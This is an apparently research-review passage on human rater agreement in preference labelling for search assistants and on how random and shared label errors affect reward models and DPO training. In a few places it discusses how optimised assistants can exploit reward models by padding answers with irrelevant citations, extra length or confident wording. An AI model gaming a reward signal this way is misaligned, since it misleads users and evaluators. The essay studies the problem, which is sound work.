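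Some of the disagreement came from oversights. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the cited passage gave those ages, but the first judge marked the sentence as having no support. Thakur and colleagues found that judges sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Judges also occasionally marked a claim as fully supported when the passage did not support it, and the researchers suspected that these judges remembered the fact from elsewhere.

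The judges also seem to have used different thresholds for the three labels. In the disputed sample, the first judges chose "no support" for 47% of the sentences, whereas the independent judge chose "full support" for 50%. GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half. Under the instructions, a passage that confirms all but the last clause of a sentence gives partial support, but a hurried or generous reader may see full support. Yes/no labels lack this middle category, which may help explain why Rehman and colleagues' two annotators agreed more often about support, though they also saw few unsupported statements.

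Helpfulness seems even harder to judge, because a rater has to decide what would help as well as whether the answer provides it. WebGPT's instructions ranked several qualities but left contractors to weigh them, so two people could notice the same faults and choose different answers. One might prefer a short answer with good sources, and the other a fuller answer with one weak citation.

The most direct comparison that includes helpfulness comes from a study of agents that use software tools, not assistants that retrieve documents. In *ATHENA*, Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) had three annotators judge how safely and how helpfully an agent carried out simulated tasks. Cohen's kappa between annotators averaged 0.76 for safety and 0.44 for helpfulness. The researchers attributed the difference to annotators disagreeing about what helpfulness meant.

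Kappa was much higher for safety than for helpfulness, and imbalanced labels cannot easily explain the difference. The automatic evaluator rated the agent safe in 86% of cases and helpful in 48%. Imbalance tends to lower kappa, so it should have lowered kappa for safety. The annotators must therefore have been considerably more consistent about safety.

There is reasonable evidence that raters agree more about support than about correctness when the same people judge both on the same assistant. It is plausible, but less well tested, that they also agree more about correctness than about helpfulness. None of these studies had the same raters judge support, correctness and helpfulness on the same answers. EdTalk's raters agreed slightly more about informativeness, which is one part of helpfulness, than about correctness, and ATHENA compared helpfulness with safety.

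### Crowd workers, staff and experts

A developer might try to improve agreement by hiring raters who know the subject. The best figures on agreement among experts come from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a platform where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature. The platform retrieves 30 relevant passages from papers and gives the same passages to two language models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and the researcher votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad".

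The 102 researchers who voted in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. To measure agreement, Zhao and colleagues selected 100 questions from each of four broad disciplines and gave each pair of answers to a second expert with a closely related background. The second expert made the same choice as the first 82% of the time, and weighted kappa was 0.76.

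Weighted kappa gives partial credit, so it is not directly comparable with the chance-corrected figure for WebGPT. The platform's overall vote counts allow a rough conversion. The first and second answers won almost equally often, and about 11% of votes were for a tie or "both bad". Two people voting at random in those proportions would agree about 40% of the time, so unweighted kappa would be about 0.70. The experts still agreed much more than WebGPT's contractors.

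Experts agreed most in healthcare, where they made the same choice 87% of the time, and least in the humanities and social sciences, at 78%. Perhaps researchers in those fields have more room to disagree about what a good answer is. But with only 100 questions per discipline, the nine-point gap could also be partly due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues also asked language models to predict which answer the experts had chosen in 2,000 comparisons without ties. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right only 65.1% of the time, so the experts evidently responded to something that o3 missed or weighed differently. It could have been knowledge of their fields or a shared taste in academic writing, and the rate at which the experts agreed with each other doesn't show which.

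Zhao and colleagues also checked votes from the wider research community, but this was a weaker test. Three of them each reviewed 50 votes and judged whether each vote was reasonable. Even as trained researchers, they could not assess 17 of the 150 because they did not know the subject well enough. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 acceptable but debatable, and 12 wrong. Since the reviewers knew how the person had voted, they may have accepted choices they would not have made themselves.

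The figures for crowd workers are lower, but come from a very different task. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) examined whether replies from assistants without retrieval helped people stay in control of their own decisions. For example, a reply might encourage a student to work through a problem or simply give the answer. The researchers recruited 468 workers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to rate 900 replies. Each reply received an average of 5.2 ratings.

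Alpha between each worker and the average of the other workers was 0.320. Averaging removes some random error, so two individual workers would probably have agreed even less. The language model o3 agreed better with the workers' average (alpha 0.583). The researchers inspected cases where people and the model disagreed, and tended to side with the model. They suggested that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or spent too little time on each reply. The workers may also have been judging a vaguer quality than SciArena's experts were. The study included attention checks, so people ignoring the task is not the only reason for the low alpha.

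An organisation's own staff have knowledge that neither group can easily match. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) describes work with the software company SAP on an assistant for human resources questions. In one example, an employee asked how to take half a day of holiday, and the correct answer was that employees in that country could take only full days. The company had many nearly identical articles that differed by region or role, so an outside expert in employment could easily approve an answer that applied to the wrong country.

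Only one in-house expert rated the answers to the 100 sampled questions in the study by Afzal and colleagues, so it could not measure agreement between raters. They acknowledged that this might have biased their results. For usability, the expert gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 3.32 out of 5, while an automatic evaluation based on a language model gave them 4.67. Without a second expert, nobody can tell whether the automatic scores were too high or the expert was unusually strict.

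The TREC judges were trained and made many support judgments, so they are closer to professional staff than to a crowd. They still overlooked things, which shows that training does not guarantee close reading. EdTalk's expert and novice had low alphas, which suggests that subject knowledge does not guarantee agreement with someone who lacks it. But with only one person in each role, their disagreement could just as easily come from differences in personality as from differences in expertise.

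Having experts rate answers in their own subjects therefore looks promising, but none of these studies had crowd workers, staff and experts rate the same answers. SciArena and HumanAgencyBench used different raters, but they also differed in the question, the scale and the assistant, so the gap in agreement between them can't be attributed to the raters alone.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

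The table brings the measurements together. Those from HumanAgencyBench and ATHENA concern systems without document retrieval and are there for scale.

| Study | What people judged | Raters | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT) | More useful of two answers | Contractors with one another | About 100 comparisons | 73%, ties count half |
| Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT) | More useful of two answers | Researchers with contractors | About 100 comparisons | 74%, ties count half |
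| Zhao and colleagues (SciArena) | Better of two answers about scientific literature | Pairs of experts | 400 comparisons | 82%; weighted kappa 0.76 |
| Farinas and colleagues (JAMN Bot) | Groundedness, 0 to 2 | Three raters | 39 answers | Alpha 0.894; Fleiss' kappa 0.848 |
| Farinas and colleagues (JAMN Bot) | Correctness, 0 to 2 | Three raters | 43 answers | Alpha 0.687; Fleiss' kappa 0.519 |
| Abeysinghe and Circi (EdTalk) | Five qualities, 1 to 5 | One expert, one novice | 40 answers | Alpha 0.12 (correctness) to 0.52 (clarity) |
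| Rehman and colleagues (ragR) | Support for a statement, yes or no | Two annotators | 175 statements | 95.4%; kappa 0.615 |
| Thakur and colleagues (TREC) | Support for a sentence, three levels | Trained judges and one independent judge | 537 sentences, all disputed between the first judge and GPT-4o | 31% to 37%; kappa −0.03 to 0.07 |
| Sturgeon and colleagues (HumanAgencyBench) | Support for a person's control over decisions | 468 crowd workers | 900 replies | Alpha 0.320, each worker against the average of the others |
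| Sadhu and colleagues (ATHENA) | Safety of an agent's actions | Three annotators | Runs from a set of 30 test cases | Kappa 0.76 |
| Sadhu and colleagues (ATHENA) | Helpfulness of an agent's actions | Three annotators | Runs from a set of 30 test cases | Kappa 0.44 |

Agreement depends partly on how close the answers are in quality. Almost any two people will prefer a clear, well-sourced answer to an irrelevant one, but they may disagree when both answers are good. JAMN Bot's figure in the last column therefore does not show that it had the best raters. The coefficients also differ, but converting them all to one coefficient would not solve this problem.

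The Bradley–Terry model gives a sense of how large this effect can be. If each rater independently prefers answer $A$ with probability $p$, two raters choose the same answer with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

When two answers have equal rewards, $p$ is 0.5 and the raters agree half the time. They agree about 61% of the time when the gap is one point, 79% when it is two, and 91% when it is three. WebGPT's rate of 73% is what the formula predicts if every pair of answers were about 1.65 points apart. Real sets contain a mixture of gaps, so a developer could raise agreement by adding more pairs with an obvious winner, even if the raters were no more careful than before.

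This may explain part of the difference between SciArena and WebGPT. SciArena drew its pairs at random from a pool that eventually held 47 models. On its leaderboard, o3 was rated 1151 and Llama 4 Scout 830, a gap that on the usual scale means o3 should win about 86% of the time. WebGPT's answers came mostly from versions of a single large model trained in different ways, so many of its pairs may have been closer in quality. But SciArena's two models worked from the same passages and wrote in a standardised format, which removed some of the differences that make a choice easy. Neither study reported agreement separately for close and distant pairs, so readers cannot tell how much of the nine-point difference is due to the experts.

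For both scores and labels, agreement coefficients such as alpha tend to fall when answers become uniformly good. If a better model had grounded nearly all of JAMN Bot's answers, alpha would probably have been lower even with the same raters.

Studies also differ in whether raters work independently. When judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, they agreed with the model 72% of the time, compared with 56% when judges worked independently. The comparison is not exact because the 72% comes from a separate set of 14 TREC topics. Still, people who see a plausible label are likely to accept it in doubtful cases, so an agreement rate collected this way partly measures their willingness to go along with the model.

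To compare two groups of raters fairly, researchers have to give both the same answers and keep their judgements independent. WebGPT's shared comparisons come closest to this for preferences. The one-point difference between contractors and researchers is too small to be meaningful with only about 100 comparisons.

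## Random error and what it costs the reward model

WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. How much the remaining disagreement harmed the reward model depends on its cause. If it came from random error, the mistakes partly cancel as labels accumulate, and a developer can estimate how many extra labels are needed to compensate. Psychologists worked out most of the necessary formulas for exam scores, and similar reasoning applies to comparisons.

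### Splitting up the variance in scores

Classical test theory combines an answer's quality and any error that raters share into a "true score" $\tau_i$, the average that answer $i$ would get from an endless supply of similar raters. Rater $j$'s observed score is then

$$x_{ij} = \tau_i + e_{ij},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is random error. The intraclass correlation is the reliability of a single rater's scores, $\rho$.

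A single error term lumps together a strict rater, a rater with unusual tastes and a rater who misread the answer. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, separates them:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + r_j + (ar)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far answer $i$ is above or below it, and $r_j$ is how generous rater $j$ is. The answer-by-rater term $(ar)_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s particular reaction to answer $i$, and the residual $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains, such as the effect of a lapse of attention. If each rater scores each answer only once, researchers cannot separate the last two terms.

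*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to ratings of emoji summaries. Eight language models summarised sentences in emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers scored how well the emojis captured each sentence's emotion, from 1 to 5. All three scored all eight models' output for 290 sentences, which gave 6,960 ratings with none missing. The task is far from document retrieval, but few studies have such complete data.

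The choice of model accounted for only 0.7% of the total variation in scores, the sentence for 18.8% and the annotator for 22.1%. The annotators' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. A separate analysis left out differences between the models' average scores, so its percentages are of a different total. In that analysis, annotators' reactions to particular sentences made up 22.9% of the variance and the residual 32.6%.

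When one rater compares two answers, the rater's generosity cancels out because $r_j$ is the same for both, but the rater's particular tastes still affect the choice. One annotator gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another gave no measurable bonus, so they would often have preferred different answers.

The 18.8% for sentences would not help a reward model either, because the assistant learns only from differences between answers to the same question. An intraclass correlation calculated across many questions also counts differences between the questions as signal, so it can make ratings look more useful for training than they are. The 0.7%, however, understates what a reward model could learn, because it covers only each model's average, and a model may do well on some sentences and badly on others.

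### Averaging several raters

Since averaging the scores of $k$ raters divides the variance of independent errors by $k$, the reliability of the average is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how reliability rises when ratings are averaged. If one rater's reliability is 0.5, the average of four raters has a reliability of 0.8. For the emoji annotators, Sadab and Sakhawat report a reliability of 0.116 for one annotator and 0.282 for the average of three, which matches the formula. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take 31 annotators.

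The formula describes the score of a single answer. A developer who wants to know which of several systems is better averages over many answers as well, and each source of error shrinks only when the average covers more of that source. For $n_p$ sentences and $n_r$ annotators, the reliability of a system's average is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{psr}^2}{n_p n_r}}.$$

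The variance between systems is $\sigma_s^2$, and $\sigma_{sr}^2$ is the variance from annotators favouring different systems. The other two terms are the variance from systems doing better on different sentences and the residual variance. Adding sentences does not reduce $\sigma_{sr}^2/n_r$. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that $G$ was 0.336 with three annotators, that reaching 0.8 would take 27, and that three could not reach it however many sentences they rated.

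Even 27 looks optimistic. The usual estimate of $\sigma_s^2$ begins by subtracting the mean square for annotators favouring different systems (20.25) from the mean square for systems (11.85). The result is negative, which statisticians normally treat as zero. On that estimate, there is no reason to expect that a larger panel would find any difference between the systems. A conventional test, which does not account for the choice of annotators, showed significant differences in 19 of 28 pairs.

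The same thing happens when language models do the rating. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed three AI judges' verdicts on the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average verdict, and differences between judges on particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In his simulations, confidence intervals that left out this variance became less trustworthy as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a figure that still depended on the judge.

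In a project like WebGPT, thousands more comparisons from the same five busy contractors would average out their random mistakes, but the reward model would still learn their tastes.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliable ratings

Random error also makes a reward model look worse than it is when researchers test it against human scores. Spearman showed in 1904 that the observed correlation between two measures is the correlation between their true scores, reduced by the unreliability of both:

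$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}.$$

Random error in ratings lowers their correlation with a reward model's scores. This reduction is called attenuation, and dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for it. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate 0.50 with one rater's, and the rater's reliability is 0.40. Even a model that predicted the true scores perfectly would reach only $\sqrt{0.40}$, or 0.63. The corrected correlation is $0.50/0.63$, or 0.79.

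The correction estimates how well the reward model tracks the average rater, who may be wrong. It also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the rater's. A reward model trained on the same rater's scores may have learned that rater's quirks, and the corrected correlation would then be too high. If researchers underestimate the reliability, the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

### Raters who pick the wrong answer

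For comparisons, the simplest model of random error is a flip. Suppose every pair has one right winner, and each rater independently picks the other answer with probability $e$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

If A and B win equally often, kappa is

$$\kappa = 2P(\text{agree}) - 1 = (1-2e)^2.$$

WebGPT's 73% agreement between raters implies an error rate of about 0.16 and a kappa of 0.46, so even a perfect reward model would score only 84% when tested against single labels from held-out pairs. A developer who saw that score might waste a lot of effort trying to raise it.

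An imperfect reward model's score needs a similar correction. If the model is right on a share $q$ of pairs and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters', it will match a share $m = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$ of the labels, so

$$q = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}.$$

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists published figures on how often various judges disagree with reference labels. One reward model in the list disagreed with 34.8% of WebGPT's labels and so matched about 65%, but on these assumptions it was right about 72% of the time.

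Taking the majority of three labels per pair would raise the share of correct labels from 84% to 93%, and taking the majority of five would raise it to 97%. Developers who keep single labels can compensate by collecting more pairs. If a label counts as $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, flipping a fraction $e$ of labels multiplies the expected value by $1-2e$, which is 0.68 here. Because the random variation in an average of $n$ labels falls only with the square root of $n$, restoring the lost precision takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. At WebGPT's rate that is 2.2 times as many, so its 16,000 training comparisons would be about as informative as 7,400 without flips.

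| Error rate $e$ | Two raters agree | Kappa | Majority of three is right | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 97% | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 73% | 0.46 | 93% | 2.2 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.36 | 90% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.16 | 78% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 52% | 0.04 | 65% | 25 times |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived the same factor more rigorously in *Provably Robust DPO*. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simplified language model with $d$ parameters, they proved that the reward lost by learning from $n$ labels, some of them flipped, is at most on the order of $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$. Keeping this limit constant requires $n$ to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$. Because the result is an upper limit and applies to a training method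 that corrects for a known flip rate, the 2.2 is a guide to how many times more labels are needed, not a measurement.

### Ties and pairs of unequal difficulty

WebGPT's contractors could declare a tie, which the flip model does not allow. Suppose two contractors had each independently declared a tie on a fifth of the pairs. Both would have declared a tie on 4% of pairs, and only one would have on 32%. With full credit for the 4% and half credit for the 32%, ties would have contributed 20 points to the 73% agreement. The other 53 points would have come from the 64% of pairs on which both chose a winner, so they would have agreed on 83% of these. That implies an error rate of about 10% when a contractor chose a winner, well below the 16% implied by the overall agreement rate.

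The assumption that all pairs are equally hard matters more. Suppose the better answer is obvious to everyone in 46% of pairs, and raters choose at random in the other 54% because the answers are equally good. Two raters would agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the others, which again comes to 73%. But even the best possible reward model would match only 73% of single labels, and it would match the majority of three raters no more often, because the other pairs have no better answer for extra raters to identify.

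If raters err independently and are never more likely to be wrong than right, any mixture of easy and hard pairs that produces 73% agreement falls between these two extremes. The best achievable score against single labels is therefore 73% to 84%, and the accuracy of a three-person majority is 73% to 93%. The flip model gives the upper end of both ranges.

Three ratings per pair cannot show whether the pairs are closer to all being equally hard or to being a mixture of obvious pairs and coin flips, because three raters would be unanimous on about 60% of pairs in either case. Five raters would be unanimous on 42% of pairs in the first case and 49% in the second, so a developer would need at least four labels on each of many pairs to see the difference.

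### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers have measured the effect of random errors by swapping the winner and loser in a chosen share of comparisons before training. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward model trained on graded preferences, which scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with a quarter of the labels corrupted. That was close to its score without added noise. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, about what guessing would give.

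These results sound better than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model with a best accuracy of 70% would score 63% if it kept 90% of that accuracy, losing 7 of its 20 points above chance.

Still, the flip model explains why accuracy should fall slowly. If a share $p$ of careful raters would prefer answer A and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is then flipped, the share of labels favouring A becomes

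$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, this probability stays on the same side of 50% as $p$. With enough data, the reward model can still learn the right winner, but with less confidence. When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On one dataset this improved calibration, because the original model had been overconfident.

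Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether label errors damage a reward model in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. He trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies that Anthropic published in 2022. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster. The gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for the model with 2 billion.

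Wu treats the smaller gap between reward scores as a loss of half the reward signal, which seems too pessimistic. A reward model should score answers closer together when the labels are less consistent, and best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on which answer scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the smaller rewards would count for less relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, but a developer could lower the penalty to match.

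More worryingly, with 10% of labels flipped, the experiment's reward model chose a different winner from the one trained on the original labels in 11% of test pairs, and with 30% flipped, in 20%. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward also rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% flipped. It seems that the model relied more on length when the labels carried less information about quality, so random mistakes by raters biased it toward longer replies.

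Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies and scored their choices with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing among more replies shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and vanished at 50%. But the scores each noisy model gave its own choices kept rising with the number of replies, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement.

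Gao and colleagues measured how label errors affect a finished language model. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, introduced errors into its labels at rates from 5% to 50%, and used DPO to train a much smaller model to summarise posts or continue conversations. The same reward model then compared the smaller model's output with its output before DPO. Up to an error rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of errors lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong, but made the model worse when half were. This acceleration fits the table of labels needed at each error rate, where going from 10% to 20% errors less than doubles the number needed, while going from 30% to 40% quadruples it.

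Experiments that flip human labels understate the true error rate, because some of the labels were already wrong. Wu notes that Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons. Under the flip model, that implies an error rate of about 25%, and flipping 30% of the labels at random would raise it to about 40%. This may be why one of Shen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models kept only 79% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF but more than 93% on two of the other datasets.

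*RLTHF* (2025) offers further evidence that HH-RLHF contains labeling errors. The researchers trained a reward model on all of HH-RLHF, then reversed the 25% of labels it disagreed with. They report that a language model trained on the altered labels did better than one trained on the originals, and conclude that they corrected more labels than they spoiled.

### Disagreement about close pairs

A defender of the Bradley–Terry model could object that much of this disagreement is not error. Under the model, raters should split when two answers are close, and their disagreement limits the gap between the two rewards. If every rater preferred A, widening the gap would always lower the training loss. A "wrong" label on a close pair also matters little, because preferring the slightly worse answer barely lowers the quality of the assistant's responses.

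Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested whether reward models can learn from labels with random error. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and had it label 300,000 pairs of responses. In one version the higher-scoring response always won, and in the other it won with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Two raters this inconsistent would agree between 55% and 66% of the time, less often than WebGPT's contractors.

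Smaller reward models learned from both consistent and noisy labels. The best reward the researchers could get by choosing among up to 8,192 responses rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99% of the variation with consistent labels and 95% with noisy ones. The reward therefore grew in the same way with both kinds of labels, though it may have been lower with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out.

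Because the curve grows slowly, dividing 300,000 consistently labeled comparisons by 2.2 would lose only about 11% of the improvement gained by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The same reduction would have a larger effect on a small dataset.

The defence is right that disagreement on close pairs does not prevent learning, but it may be no less harmful than careless clicking. Gao and colleagues compared labels whose errors were spread evenly over all pairs with labels that had Bradley–Terry errors, which are concentrated on close pairs. At the same overall error rate, the two kinds of error did about equal harm. The test somewhat disadvantaged the Bradley–Terry labels, because a win rate counts a narrow victory as much as a wide one and gives no credit for avoiding serious mistakes. Even so, the result does not support the idea that errors on close pairs are nearly harmless.

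Gao and colleagues also tried discarding close pairs. When the errors followed Bradley–Terry, keeping only pairs whose winner had at least an 80% chance of being preferred improved the trained model, even though it removed over half the data. Discarding did not help when errors were evenly spread, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. A developer could not copy this exactly, because the researchers knew the correct rewards and could identify the close pairs without error.

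Consistently wrong labels on close pairs can still do a lot of harm. When Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of HH-RLHF pairs, the smaller reward model's choices changed in 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when he flipped half of all labels at random. Reversing the clearest 30% changed its choices in 23% of test pairs. Real raters would mislabel close pairs this consistently only if most of them made the same mistake, which is a different problem from random disagreement.

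Bradley–Terry also has no way to represent carelessness on clear pairs. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* that a model trained on flipped labels learns the log-odds of the flipped preferences instead of the original ones. If 10% of labels are flipped, a true reward gap of one point appears as 0.78, a gap of two points appears as 1.42, and no gap can appear larger than 2.2, however obvious the winner. Two gaps of 0.78 add up to 1.56 rather than 1.42, so no single set of rewards can fit all these gaps exactly.

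### Training methods that allow for flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it during training. Let $L$ be the ordinary loss for the label as recorded and $L'$ the loss if the label were reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced $L$ with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This equals the loss for the correct label when averaged over the chance of a flip, so the flips no longer bias the model. The loss does become more variable, because the formula divides by a number that approaches zero as the flip rate approaches one half. An older method, conservative DPO, uses $(1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L'$, which softens every label. Flips have already moved the apparent preferences towards 50%, and softening moves them further.

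Qu and colleagues compared these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped in a summarisation dataset and in HH-RLHF. GPT-5.1 compared each method's output on 800 prompts with that of ordinary DPO, which makes no allowance for flipped labels. A score of 1 means equal wins and losses, and 2 means the method always won. The corrected loss scored between 1.22 and 1.41, while conservative DPO scored between 0.76 and 0.91, worse than ordinary DPO.

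The paper's own method learns a weight for each comparison, and scored between 1.24 and 1.61. With 20% of the summarisation labels flipped, it gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, it barely distinguished the two, with weights of 0.52 and 0.50.

Conservative DPO did better in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), where the chance of a flip depended on features of the pair, such as length. Both conservative DPO and the corrected loss held up better than ordinary DPO as flips increased. The studies measured success differently, and each found its own new method performed best, so the ranking of methods is still uncertain.

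Evenly spread flips also suit the corrected loss unusually well, because it applies a single flip rate to all pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing that rate by testing values on held-out data. With human raters, the rate would vary by rater and question, and overestimating it would make the model more confident than the raters' preferences justify.

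## Errors that raters share

Collecting more labels does not correct a mistake that most raters make, because each new label is likely to repeat it. The reward model then learns to score answers higher when they benefit from the mistake, and training steers the assistant towards those answers.

### Counting citations

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is better. In 60 pairs, the better answer also has more citations. In the other 40, the worse answer has more because it cites pages that do not support its claims. The raters never open the cited pages, and they pick the answer with more citations 90% of the time in both groups.

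Two of these raters would pick the same answer 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), as often as SciArena's pairs of experts did. If all their errors were random flips, this agreement would mean that each rater judged 90% of the pairs correctly. In fact, each judges only 58% correctly ($0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1$).

A majority vote makes the labels worse on the 40 pairs where the citations mislead. A single rater gets 10% of those pairs right, a majority of three gets 3%, and a majority of five gets less than 1%. Collecting more pairs only lets the reward model estimate more precisely how much raters like citations. The usual test on held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem, because a reward model that only counted citations would match 90% of the raters' labels.

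Rewarding citations does little harm at first, because the better answer usually has more of them. This changes when an assistant is optimised against the reward model, because irrelevant citations also raise the score. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 points per citation, and only three pages on the web are relevant to a question. An answer that cites all three earns 0.9 points for its citations. Adding ten irrelevant links raises that to 3.9, and the reward model then predicts that 95% of raters would prefer the padded answer. Among otherwise similar candidates, best-of-64 sampling would pick the most padded one, and reinforcement learning would make padding more common.

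Having raters compare the padded answers could correct the reward model if they found 13 citations absurd, but the new labels would reinforce the error if they kept judging answers by their number of citations.

### Citations and sources in Search Arena

Votes from real users suggest that people tend to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues ran a public website where people put questions to two unnamed assistants with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations with 13 models, and 12,652 votes. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model that included differences between the two answers, such as length and number of citations. A positive coefficient means that users tended to prefer the answer with more of that feature. The coefficient was 0.334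 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations.

The researchers also used language models to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit advantage in either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect, so there was no clear sign that users penalised them.

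Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with more citations may also contain more of what the user wanted. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were attached to claims that differed only subtly from the source, and a user could easily have accepted those claims even after opening the page. Users also responded to much more than the number of citations, since models that reasoned before answering generally cited fewer sources but won more votes than similar models that did not reason. The results are therefore good evidence that votes do a poor job of separating useful citations from useless ones, but weaker evidence that adding useless citations wins votes.

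The kind of source mattered less. After allowing for the number of citations, the coefficients were 0.073 for technology sites, 0.061 for community platforms such as Substack, 0.057 for social media and −0.071 for Wikipedia. When the researchers read some of the rejected answers, they found more plausible explanations for the Wikipedia result than a shared prejudice against a fairly reliable source. Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. In one case, a user with a question about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages. A reward model trained on such votes could still wrongly penalize Wikipedia citations in answers to other kinds of questions, such as those about medieval history.

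### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many factual errors people notice. They had language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things, with hidden instructions to write cautiously in some cases and assertively in others. Crowd workers, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained various errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

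| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers missed many errors in every style, but how they ranked the styles matters more for training. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. A reward model trained on the workers' labels would therefore learn to treat assertive answers as more accurate. The researchers' own figures are also uncertain, because 300 answers across five writing styles leave at most about 60 for each, and because the researchers knew what they were testing. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

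AC1, a measure of agreement between raters, could easily be high even when raters share errors, because it can be high whenever they mark very few answers as wrong. In an earlier experiment in the study by Hosking and colleagues, AC1 was 0.64 for factual errors, which they describe as good agreement.

Factual errors also had little influence on overall ratings. When a separate group of workers scored answers from 1 to 5, a refusal to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation does not show that workers liked answers for their assertiveness.

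Models can sound confident without good grounds, which makes confidence a poor thing to reward. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations were and the model's internal certainty. The study scored assertiveness with another model, whose scores correlated at 0.55 with people's judgements.

### Judging support instead of truth

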